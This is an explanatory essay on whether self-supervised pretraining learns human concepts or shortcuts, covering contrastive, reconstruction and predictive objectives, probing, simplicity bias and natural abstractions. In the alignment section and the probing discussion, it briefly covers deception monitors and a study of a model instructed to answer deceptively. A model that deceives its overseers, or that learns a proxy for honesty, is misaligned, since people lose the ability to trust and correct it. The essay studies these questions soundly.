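# Does self-supervised pretraining learn human concepts or shortcuts?

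## The question and what would count as an answer

Self-supervised pretraining is training on unlabelled data, with targets taken from the data itself, such as the next word of a sentence or a hidden region of an image. Most large AI models begin this way, and developers later train them on human instructions and ratings. During pretraining, no annotator marks which photographs contain a cow or which sentences are lies. The model may still learn something close to the concepts people use, or it may learn simpler substitutes that happen to work for the training task. Which it learns depends on the kind of model and on what "having" a concept means.

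A training program cuts two random crops from a photograph of a cow in a green field, mixes them with crops from thousands of other photographs, and rewards the model for picking out the pair that belongs together. The model can succeed by recognising the cow in both crops or by matching the green of the grass. Sometimes only the grass can help, since a random crop may miss the cow. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, ran into this problem when they built SimCLR, a system that learns from such pairs. They found that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell crops of one image from crops of another, and they suspected that networks would exploit this "shortcut". They therefore distorted the colours of the crops at random, which made colour less useful for matching them. When they raised the distortion from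 an eighth of full strength to full strength, a simple classifier that named objects from SimCLR's internal numbers improved from 59.6% to 63.2% accuracy. The same change slightly lowered the accuracy of a network that learned from labels, from 77.0% to 75.7%, presumably because the labels already train that network to recognise objects.

A model's representation of an input is the list of internal numbers it computes for that input. A feature is a property of the input that a representation may encode, such as colour, object class or, for text, how common a word is.

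### Four ways to train without labels

Crop matching is an example of contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of two views of one example and pushes different examples apart. The input is one crop of the cow photograph and the target is the other crop. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same photograph, SimCLR minimises

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

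where $z_i$ is a vector computed from view $i$, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply near misses count, and the sum runs over every other view in the batch. A batch of 8,192 photographs gives each pair 16,382 distractors. Nothing in the formula mentions objects. Any feature that the two views share and the distractors lack will lower the loss. Some related methods drop the pushing apart and only pull matching views together. As Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, explain, these methods need another safeguard against collapse, the useless solution in which every input gets the same representation, and they find it in an asymmetry between the two networks that process the views.

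Reconstruction trains a model to restore the hidden or compressed parts of its input. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches, hide 75% of them at random, and train the model to predict the missing pixel values, with the mean squared error over the hidden patches as the loss. They hide so much because a model can restore a single missing patch from its neighbours with little understanding of objects or scenes. In the cow photograph, for example, it could fill in a missing patch of pasture by extending the pasture around it, without any concept of a cow.

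In joint-embedding prediction, a model predicts the representation of a hidden part of its input rather than the raw pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, train a model this way on more than a million hours of internet video. The input might be a clip of a cow crossing a field with some segments removed. A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights, computes the target representation for the missing segments. The loss is $\|P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y)\|_1$, where $x$ is the masked clip, $y$ is the full clip, $E$ is the encoder, $\bar{E}$ is its averaged copy and $P$ is a predictor. Assran and colleagues argue that such a model can represent the path of a moving object while ignoring unpredictable detail, such as the location of each blade of grass, which pixel prediction would force it to model. But the target representation is also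 learned, so training also determines which details it keeps.

Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The cow is eating the", for example, the target is "grass". The loss is $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. He et al. note that people made words and that words are dense with meaning, whereas a pixel carries almost no meaning. A language model's targets are therefore already sorted into human categories, but this doesn't establish that the model groups things as people do.

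In practice, training methods can combine these objectives. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model with 7 billion parameters that builds on the view-matching methods, and notes that recent methods in that family also train models to restore masked patches.

### When a feature counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the phrase "shortcut learning" as a single name for failures that researchers had been studying separately as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. In the paper's smallest example, a network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is in one of the other two corners. The network sorts new pictures of this kind very well but drops to random guessing when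 the shapes appear elsewhere, because it learned to use location. People would have used shape, but both rules fit the training pictures equally well, so the pictures gave no indication of which rule the network's makers intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

A shortcut is a feature that serves the training objective but fails to track the intended concept when conditions change, so whether a feature is a shortcut depends on which concept was intended. Cows do stand on grass, and a model that associates the two has learned a fact about the world. People use such associations too. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that people react faster to objects in an expected setting, although their performance drops much less than that of networks when the setting is missing. Someone mapping vegetation from aerial photographs would want a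 model to detect the grass and ignore the cows.

This relativity is a particular problem for self-supervised pretraining, because the training task has no labels to show what anyone intended. Often the designers' intentions enter through the way they alter the data. When Chen and colleagues distort colours, they build in the assumption that colour does not define an object. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) describes such alterations as a way to encode domain knowledge, such as the fact that a rotated image keeps its meaning. A vision model that ignores colour may therefore reflect its designers' concepts rather than any tendency of unlabelled data to produce human ones.

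When the data fit several answers, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it infers. The best-known inductive bias of neural networks is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple functions or easily learned features before, or instead of, complex ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) traces it to the architecture, especially the activation functions, with some reinforcement from gradient descent. Simplicity bias helps networks generalise, but it can also lead them to learn shortcuts. Any claim that a network learned "the simple feature" needs to define "simple", because measures of simplicity can disagree. Chang and colleagues adjusted an image model in five steps meant to make its function progressively simpler. An earlier measure of simplicity stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 throughout, while their own, which compares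 the model's sensitivity to coarse and to fine image detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

### Decodable, dominant, relied on

The claim that a model has the concept of a cow can mean three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others. It can mean that the concept is decodable, so a small classifier can read it from the model's representation. It can mean that the concept is dominant, accounting for much of the variation in the representation and so determining which inputs have similar representations. Or it can mean that the model relies on the concept, so that it governs the model's outputs or how the model generalizes to a new task.

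An invented example shows how far they can come apart. Suppose a model represents four photographs with two numbers each.

| Photograph | First number (ground colour) | Second number (animal) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 10 | 1 |
| Cow on sand | −10 | 1 |
| Horse on grass | 10 | −1 |
| Horse on sand | −10 | −1 |

The animal is perfectly decodable from the sign of the second number, but colour accounts for 100/101 of the variance, about 99%. The cow on grass is at distance 2 from the horse on grass and at distance 20 from the other cow, so a search for similar pictures using this model would return pictures with the same ground. Multiplying the second number by 100 would make the animal dominant, yet a classifier could extract exactly the same information from the new representation as from the old one.

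Neither fact settles what the model relies on. If its output depends only on the second number, the model relies on the animal, however much colour dominates the distances. Suppose the model then gets a new task with two labelled examples, the cow on grass as a "yes" and the horse on sand as a "no". A linear classifier that starts from zero and learns by gradient descent reaches weights proportional to (10, 1). For the cow on sand it computes 10 × (−10) + 1 × 1 = −99, a firm "no". If all four photographs are labelled by animal, the same procedure puts all its weight on the second number and makes no mistakes. So even when a concept is perfectly decodable, a classifier can rely mostly on a more dominant one if labels are few and the two are confounded in the examples.

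Researchers usually measure decodability with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation. For a representation $h$, the probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ and learns only $W$ and $b$, from labelled examples. High accuracy shows that the representation contains the information in an accessible form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that it does not show whether the model depends on that information. In one set of experiments in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a probe decoded an easy feature from an untrained network with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance.

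A linear probe's failure is ambiguous as well, because the probe can miss structure that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The masked autoencoders of He and colleagues show that a linear probe can also make two networks look much further apart than fine-tuning does. When they deepened the part of the network that reconstructs the pixels, from one block to eight, linear-probe accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, but accuracy after fine-tuning, in which the whole network goes on learning from labels, barely changed (84.8% to 84.9%).

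A higher probe score also doesn't show that a feature matters more in the representation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe on wav2vec2, a speech model, identifies the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but it treats whether speaker identity matters more as a question these scores cannot answer. It also cautions that a probe for grammatical category may succeed by recognizing the individual word.

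In real networks too, the features that dominate a representation can differ from the ones the network relies on. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that had to report two independent features of its input, an easy one that a linear rule captures and a hard one that needs a highly nonlinear rule. The network made no errors on new data, so it was using both features. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which also reports that such biases affect which features a model uses in a later classification task.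 The variance a feature explains is therefore a poor guide to whether a model computes that feature now, but a better guide to whether the model will use it in a later task.

The most pertinent test of whether a model relies on information that can be decoded from it concerns truth. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads "true" or "false" from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the model's internal activity into 16,384 components and ranked them by how closely each lined up with the probe, then by how strongly the model's answer responded to each. The top 100 components in the two rankings had 12 in common. Deleting components that ranked high in both flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that ranked high only for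 alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

The small overlap is the more informative result, because the second ranking selects components for their effect on the answer, so deleting those should flip more answers. The gap in flipped answers also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The components that only the probe favoured therefore had some effect on the answer, but they were a weak guide to what drove it.

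### Why alignment researchers care

Developers state their aims for AI systems in ordinary human concepts. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude not to deceive or manipulate the people who oversee it, and to avoid catastrophic or irreversible actions. Techniques that point a model at "honesty" or "harm" select something the model can already represent, or can easily come to represent. If the closest available feature is "what a typical reader would accept as true", then training examples with well-informed readers will fit that feature as well as they fit honesty, just as photographs of cows on grass fit "green" as well as they fit "cow". The two features differ only when the readers are wrong. A monitor that watches a model's internal activity for deception needs the concept to be decodable in the situations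 where deception occurs. Training on a modest number of examples, in the hope that the model will extend them as a person would, requires more, because the model has to favour the intended concept over anything else that fits the examples.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical arguments can show which representation minimises a given objective, under stated assumptions about the data. They also give reasons to expect models to converge on human concepts. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind, including human minds, will converge on the same summaries of the world. It is unclear whether a large network trained on real data meets the assumptions behind these arguments. Esser and colleagues still list it as an open question which representations a model can learn from altered copies of the data, and with which inductive biases.

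In controlled training experiments, researchers add the competing features to the data themselves, so they know what there was to learn and can change one thing at a time. These experiments give the clearest evidence about cause, including evidence of feature suppression, in which a network fails to learn one feature because an easier one already satisfies the objective. But the experiments are artificial, since natural images do not contain just two distinct features of known difficulty, and most of the networks are small.

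To compare models with people, researchers give both the same inputs and look at which items each treats as similar or where each makes mistakes. These studies bear most directly on whether a concept is human-like, and they mostly address dominance. Their weakness is that a model can match people's behaviour while using a different method. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar problem with laboratory rats, which seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in colour despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint.

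If separately trained models arrive at similar representations, the cause could be the structure of the world, the data the models shared, or a shared simplicity bias that makes easy features dominate in all of them. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by how they arrange inputs relative to one another. A network that performed both an easy and a hard task closely resembled networks that performed only the easy task, and was very different from networks that performed only the hard one. Even networks that performed the same hard task were not especially similar to each other.

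Only experiments that change a trained model can show directly what it relies on. The experimenter alters or deletes a feature inside the network and watches whether the output changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, grades claims that a network "represents" something from weak decodability to steerability. Weak decodability means that a probe finds a correlated signal in familiar data, and steerability means that editing the signal changes what the model does. An edit can mislead if it removes more than its target or pushes the network into states it never normally enters. Tiwari and colleagues checked for this. Their main deletion removed 5.7% of the activity vector's size on average, and the model still answered "true" or "false" in the proper form. Even an edit that avoids these problems tests only the inputs the experimenter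 tried, and a model that relies on the animal in one set of photographs may rely on the grass in another.

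## Theory: which features the training objectives favour

Researchers can replace the network with a much simpler model to work out whether training on crops of a cow photograph will favour the cow or the grass. Most of the proofs below concern linear or single-neuron models trained on artificial data in which the researchers set the strength of each feature. The accompanying experiments only partly test whether real networks behave the same way.

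### Contrastive learning with limited room

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, proved that contrastive learning can discard the feature a later task needs, even though a model that kept it would reach the same loss. Their artificial photographs have the form

$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + y_{\mathrm{sub}}\,\phi_2 v_2 + \rho\,\phi_k v_k + \xi$$

where the $v$'s are perpendicular directions of length 1, $\xi$ is noise, and $y$, $y_{\mathrm{sub}}$ and $\rho$ each equal 1 or −1 at random. In their illustration, $y$ separates dogs from cats (the class), $y_{\mathrm{sub}}$ separates fluffy animals from the rest (the subclass), and $\rho$ separates one background from another, such as grass from forest. The index $k$ takes a random value from 3 to $K$, so each photograph contains only one of $K-2$ kinds of background feature. The constants $\phi$ set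 the strength of each feature.

The model computes $p$ numbers, $f(x) = Wx + b$. Training minimises the spectral contrastive loss, which theorists often use in place of SimCLR's:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are altered copies of the same photograph, and $x^-$ is a copy of a randomly chosen photograph. The first term rewards agreement between the representations of $x$ and $x^+$, and the second penalises overlap between those of $x$ and $x^-$.

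Suppose a feature has variance $\lambda$ across the photographs and the model gives it a squared weight $a$. Ignoring noise, the feature contributes $-2a\lambda + a^2\lambda^2$ to this loss. This is lowest at $a = 1/\lambda$, where it equals −1, so every feature can lower the loss by the same amount, whatever its variance. A model with $p$ outputs can hold $p$ features, and any $p$ of them minimise the loss equally well. But a feature with smaller variance needs a larger weight. If training settles on the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, the model keeps the $p$ features with the largest variance.

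The exact theorem covers models with $3 \le p \le K$ and ranks the numbers

$$1,\quad \phi_1^2,\quad \phi_2^2,\quad \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\quad \dots,\quad \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}$$

The leading 1 belongs to the constant term $b$, which takes up its own dimension. The other numbers are the variances of the features. If $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest, then with high probability some minimiser of the loss represents the class, but the minimum-norm minimiser gives the class a weight of exactly zero. If it is among them, the minimum-norm minimiser represents the class.

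For an example, take $K = 4$ and give the features strengths of 0.6 (class), 0.4 (subclass), 1 and 1.2 (two kinds of background).

| Feature | Variance | Squared weight if kept | With 3 outputs | With 4 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant term | 1 | 1 | kept | kept |
| Carpet or tiles | 0.72 | 1.39 | kept | kept |
| Grass or forest | 0.50 | 2 | kept | kept |
| Dog or cat | 0.36 | 2.78 | dropped | kept |
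| Fluffy or not | 0.16 | 6.25 | dropped | dropped |

A model with three outputs could encode "dog or cat" instead of "grass or forest" and keep the same loss of −3, but its squared weights would sum to 5.17 instead of 4.39. The minimum-norm solution therefore leaves out the class, and no linear probe on its outputs could tell dogs from cats better than chance. With a fourth output, the minimum-norm solution includes the class.

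Extra outputs do not always help. In a second theorem, the backgrounds are so varied that almost certainly no two photographs share one, and the random alterations slightly blur the class and subclass but leave the background intact. The minimum-norm solution then ignores the class however many outputs the model has. Xue and colleagues therefore propose altering the background as well, much as SimCLR's colour distortion alters colour.

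They also tested deep networks. They added an extra channel to each photograph in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The channel carried one random bit unrelated to the picture. They then trained networks of different widths, with larger embeddings in the wider networks. A linear classifier on the narrowest network's representation named the category correctly 11.67% of the time, compared with 34.11% at 16 times that width and 38.51% at 32 times. In a similar test on handwritten digits, more random bits made the suppression worse and larger embeddings reduced it, although it persisted with 15 bits. These results fit the theorems, but the wider networks were also larger overall, so some of the gain may come from extra capacity rather than spare dimensions.

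Labels can cause a related failure. When Xue and colleagues treated all photographs of a class as matching pairs, the minimum-norm solution did not distinguish subclasses within a class. A deep network trained this way on CIFAR-100, with labels for 20 broad classes, learned to tell the finer categories apart over the first 200 passes through the data, then gradually lost the ability. Adding the labelled and unlabelled losses helped with both failures. On the digits with random bits, it raised accuracy from 61.21% to 79.37%.

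A feature's variance depends on which photographs are in the training set. If every photograph showed the same field, the grass would have no variance and so no advantage. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio models, similarly claims that the make-up of a contrastive batch determines which attribute the model learns, not only how efficiently it learns. Whether a feature counts as suppressed, like whether it counts as a shortcut, depends on what someone wants the model to learn. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which concerns the diagnosis of a form of leukaemia, says suppression occurs when a representation misses one or more of a chosen family of target features.

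The linear model leaves out much of what makes a real shortcut easy. Every feature in it is already a direction in the input, so detecting a dog takes no more computation than detecting grass, and a feature is "easy" only in the sense that it varies a lot. The model also treats backgrounds as independent of the animals, whereas real cows tend to stand on grass. Finally, gradient descent may not reach the minimum-norm solution. In Xue and colleagues' simulations, linear models trained by gradient descent did drop the class at the predicted point, but the paper notes that researchers still disagree about which solutions gradient descent prefers in problems of this type.

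### Pixel error and agreement between views

Reconstruction losses favour features with high variance. In the four photographs from the earlier table, ground colour is 10 or −10 and the animal is 1 or −1. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If it can keep only one number per photograph, the mean squared error is 1 when it keeps the colour and 100 when it keeps the animal. More generally, a linear autoencoder learns the directions of greatest variance, which is why Esser and colleagues relate it to principal component analysis, the classical statistical method for finding those directions.

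Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, showed that the directions with the most pixel variance can be a poor basis for recognising objects. They reduced the photographs in TinyImageNet, a standard benchmark, to the highest-variance directions, which together explain 90% of the pixel variance. A network trained and tested on these reduced images classified 45% of them correctly. When they instead kept only low-variance directions, which explain 20% of the variance, a network classified 55% correctly.

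An autoencoder with enough capacity eventually learns the low-variance directions, but exponentially more slowly than the high-variance ones. Its reconstruction error gives little indication of whether it has learned them. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs in ten categories, and also used labels to train one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy could vary from 50% to almost 90%.

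Balestriero and LeCun proved for linear models that masking, or hiding parts of the image, can help later classification, whereas adding random noise to the pixels does not. How much masking helps depends on the size of the masked patches and on the data. On a set of handwritten digits, where pixel variance already matched the categories well, most kinds of masking made classification worse.

The alternative is to compare representations instead of pixels. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out exactly when this is better for linear models. On one side they put reconstruction from an altered input. On the other they put methods that match two altered views, a family in which they include SimCLR. Suppose a feature has variance $\lambda$ and the random alterations add noise of variance $\nu$ to it. When features and noise lie along separate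 directions, their solutions amount to ranking features by these scores and keeping the highest:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda + \nu}} \qquad\qquad \text{view matching: } \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \nu}$$

The view-matching score is the share of the variance that comes from the feature rather than the alterations. This score does not depend on the feature's scale, so a faint feature that the alterations barely change scores higher than a strong one that they heavily distort. The reconstruction score increases with the feature's scale.

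The difference can be large in the cow photographs. If the animal has variance 1, the ground colour has variance 100, and the alterations add noise of variance 0.5 to the animal, view matching ranks the animal first once the colour noise has a variance above 50. Reconstruction requires colour noise with a variance above 14,900. Reconstruction has the advantage when the ground colour is a weak feature. With a ground colour variance of 0.25, it ranks the animal first without any colour noise, while view matching needs colour noise with a variance above 0.125.

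Van Assel and colleagues also proved that more data cannot replace suitable alterations. In their model, a supervised learner with enough labelled examples will ignore the irrelevant features however the inputs are altered. Both kinds of self-supervised learner will ignore them only if the alterations disturb them enough, even with infinitely many examples. So, at least for these linear models, designers must have some idea of what is irrelevant before training starts and build it into the alterations.

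Their experiments with deep networks agree with the predicted direction. They degraded photographs with increasing pixelation, noise or blur, and tested the representations with linear probes. From the mildest to the most severe level, masked autoencoders lost an average of 25.1% of their initial accuracy, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are both view-matching methods. The size of the gap may partly reflect the use of linear probes, which can understate what a masked autoencoder has learned, as He and colleagues' fine-tuning results showed.

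The proof covers agreement between views, which is simpler than V-JEPA 2's task of predicting the representation of a hidden segment. *Predictive Closure* (2026) argues that this kind of training selects features in sets, because what a feature adds to the objective depends on which other features the model keeps. In artificial image sequences, strengthening one predictive link within a set could improve the representation of its members at the expense of a rival set, even though the rival had not changed. Even a highly predictive set could lose out if it needed more capacity than the representation had. A model trained this way might keep the parts of a walking cow together because their positions predict one another, but it might also keep the parts of a panning background together for the same reason.

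### The cost of describing a rule

Recognising a cow from pixels takes far more computation than recognising green, a difference that linear models cannot express. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to use it. In its experiments, networks learned from labelled data in which one simple feature and several complex ones all predicted the label. The networks relied on the simple feature alone. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined this behaviour rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

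Outside such experiments, a complex feature often predicts better than a simple one, and the question is how much better it has to be. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer it with the minimum description length principle. On this principle, the best rule for a dataset is the one that lets a sender transmit the answers in the fewest bits, counting the bits needed to send the rule itself. For $N$ examples, the cost of a rule $p$ is

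$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its errors.

Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while the intended concept takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut costs 550 bits in total and the concept 1,100. With 10,000 examples, the shortcut costs 5,050 and the concept 2,000. They break even at

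$$N = \frac{1000 - 50}{0.5 - 0.1} = 2375$$

and beyond 2,375 examples the concept wins. Here more data helps. If the shortcut leaves no more errors than the concept, however, there is no break-even point, and no amount of data makes the concept worth its cost. That was the situation in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, where the simple feature already predicted the answer perfectly.

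More data can also do harm. Suppose a third rule identifies the source of each example, such as the camera that took the picture, and uses the quirks of that source to make predictions. It takes 5,000 bits to describe but leaves only 0.05 bits of error per example, so its total number of bits falls below the concept's at 80,000 examples. Between 2,375 and 80,000 examples, the intended concept has the lowest total. Above 80,000, a learner that follows the principle switches to the third rule and becomes more accurate on familiar data but less reliable on data from a new source.

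Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and it could use the digit's shape, its colour, or a watermark from a bank of random patterns. Colour was a simple shortcut, while the watermarks were accurate but hard to memorise. Across many versions of the task, the dataset size at which trained networks switched between features correlated at 0.976 with the size the theory predicted. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory's idealised learner switches all at once.

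The fit is strong, but it depends on how they measured $L(p)$. They estimated it from the extra errors a network makes while learning a feature by itself, so a simple feature is by definition one that networks learn from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature by itself predicts which one they favour when features compete. It doesn't show that the favoured features are simple in any sense independent of the network.

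This argument concerns supervised learning, but it carries over most directly to next-token prediction, where the next token takes the place of the label and the loss is already a code length. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, a rule that takes a million bits to describe shortens the total code if it saves more than a millionth of a bit per token on average. Training a language model with enough capacity would therefore favour intricate and rarely useful concepts, but it would equally favour the quirks of particular websites. Contrastive and reconstruction losses measure other things, so these numbers don't apply to them. The case where a shortcut removes every error probably does carry over. If the green of the grass is enough to match every pair of crops, recognising the cow removes no further errors, however many photographs of the same kind are added.

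Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of the concept that remains to be learned for a later task, because the model already encodes some of the structure it needs. If pretraining cut the concept's description in the example from 1,000 bits to 150, the break-even point would fall from 2,375 labelled examples to 250. However, pretraining may also shorten the shortcut's description, and probably would if ground colour dominates the representation. The theory also assumes that the competing rules use entirely separate features, whereas a real network can combine some of each.

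### Simple statistics before complicated ones

Models also learn some features earlier in training than others. The clearest recent evidence comes from diffusion models, image generators that learn by removing noise from pictures and so belong with the reconstruction methods. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on small grey photographs. During training, they also tested it on artificial images that matched the photographs only in their pairwise statistics, meaning the average brightness of each pixel and the way each pair of pixels varies together. For about the first thousand training steps, the model removed noise equally well from both kinds of image, so it was using only pairwise statistics. Afterwards it did better on the photographs, so it had begun to use higher-order statistics, the patterns among three or more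 pixels that edges and shapes depend on.

To explain the order, Bardone and colleagues analysed a denoiser with a single neuron. Its inputs have $d$ dimensions and look like plain noise except along two hidden directions. Along the first, the variance is higher than elsewhere, which pairwise statistics reveal. Along the second, the variance is ordinary but the values do not follow a bell curve, which only higher-order statistics reveal. The neuron's weights start out almost perpendicular to both directions, with an overlap $\alpha$ of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each training step then increases the overlap by an amount proportional to

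$$\alpha^{k-1}$$

where $k$ is the order of the simplest statistic that reveals the direction: 2 for the first and 4 for the second. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 1,024 and $\alpha$ starts near 1/32. The push towards the first direction is then proportional to 1/32, and the push towards the second to 1/32,768. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the neuron needs about $d$ examples to find the first direction and at least $d^3$ to find the second, or roughly a thousand against a billion.

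The gap closes when the hidden causes behind the two directions are positively correlated. The neuron then learns both with only slightly more than $d$ examples, provided its initial weights point the right way, because learning the easy direction draws it towards the hard one. This suggests that an easy feature need not always prevent a network from learning a harder, correlated one. The grass could in principle help a network learn to detect the cow, as long as the training task still rewards detecting the cow once the network has learned the grass.

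Bardone and colleagues acknowledge that the cubic estimate is far too pessimistic for real photographs, since their full-sized model moved past pairwise statistics within about a thousand steps. The proof also keeps the neuron's weights at a fixed length. Without that constraint, the weights can shrink to zero for several common designs, although wider networks often avoid this in experiments. The learning order seems more robust than the exact numbers, since earlier studies also found it in image classifiers and in next-token prediction, where models learn short word sequences first.

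A network can still use a feature that it learns late, as the diffusion model did with higher-order statistics. But training may stop before the network has learned that feature well, and Lampinen and colleagues found that features learned early tend to keep a larger share of the representation.

### When the cheap features are the human ones

The results all show an advantage for efficient features, though "efficient" can mean that a feature needs only a small weight, greatly reduces pixel error, has a short description or can be learned from few examples. Features that are widespread in the data tend to do well by most of these measures, because they have high variance and because a rule about them helps on many examples. Mathematically, such features can be human concepts. In Xue and colleagues' model, the representation retains the class whenever it is among the strongest features. Balestriero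 and LeCun found that on images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification need much the same information, even when the representation has only a fifth as many dimensions as the input. In Marty and colleagues' experiment, networks relied on the shape of the digit over a range of dataset sizes because the watermarks were hard to memorise. The proofs deal with features such as class, colour and variance, so they don't show whether training would favour a more abstract concept, such as honesty.

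A stronger simplicity bias can also make a model better at handling images unlike those it was trained on, but easier to fool with tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. Chang and colleagues found this tradeoff when they varied the strength of the bias in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and trained it further on labelled images. People cope fairly well with both kinds of image, so a stronger bias brought the models closer to human performance on the first test and further from it on the second.

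## Theory: why prediction might lead to shared concepts

A learner that predicts one part of the world from another has to keep the information that the two parts share. If what many parts of the world share is also what people have words for, training on unlabelled data could produce human concepts. This argument relies on the structure of the world, whereas simplicity bias is a property of the learner, so both could affect the same network.

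### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument is the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
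- Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

An engineer can predict what the rest of a gearbox will do from a gear's angle alone, without tracking the gear's many atoms. Wentworth attributes such summaries largely to chaos. When balls bounce around in a box, small uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict them. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so these are the only quantities that an observer some distance away can use.

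The telephone theorem makes part of this precise. When a message passes down a line of people, and each hears only the person before, information about the original message cannot increase, so the amount that remains eventually levels off. Any information that survives indefinitely depends on quantities that pass from person to person without error. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives a full proof, but its authors don't think the theorem establishes abstractability. The theorem concerns the limit of infinite distance, whereas a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy. The theorem also doesn't establish how many quantities survive. Wentworth had called the claim about small summaries "basically proven" but later conceded that this was too strong.

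He treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. One everyday piece of evidence is that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so a child must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*. But people have similar brains, so agreement between them is only weak evidence about other kinds of mind. Convergence is the claim that mathematics can address most directly.

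### Natural latents

Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same events and make the same predictions, but explain the events with different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

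Split the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

The left-hand condition, mediation, means that once $\Lambda$ is known, neither part gives any more information about the other. The right-hand condition, redundancy, means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

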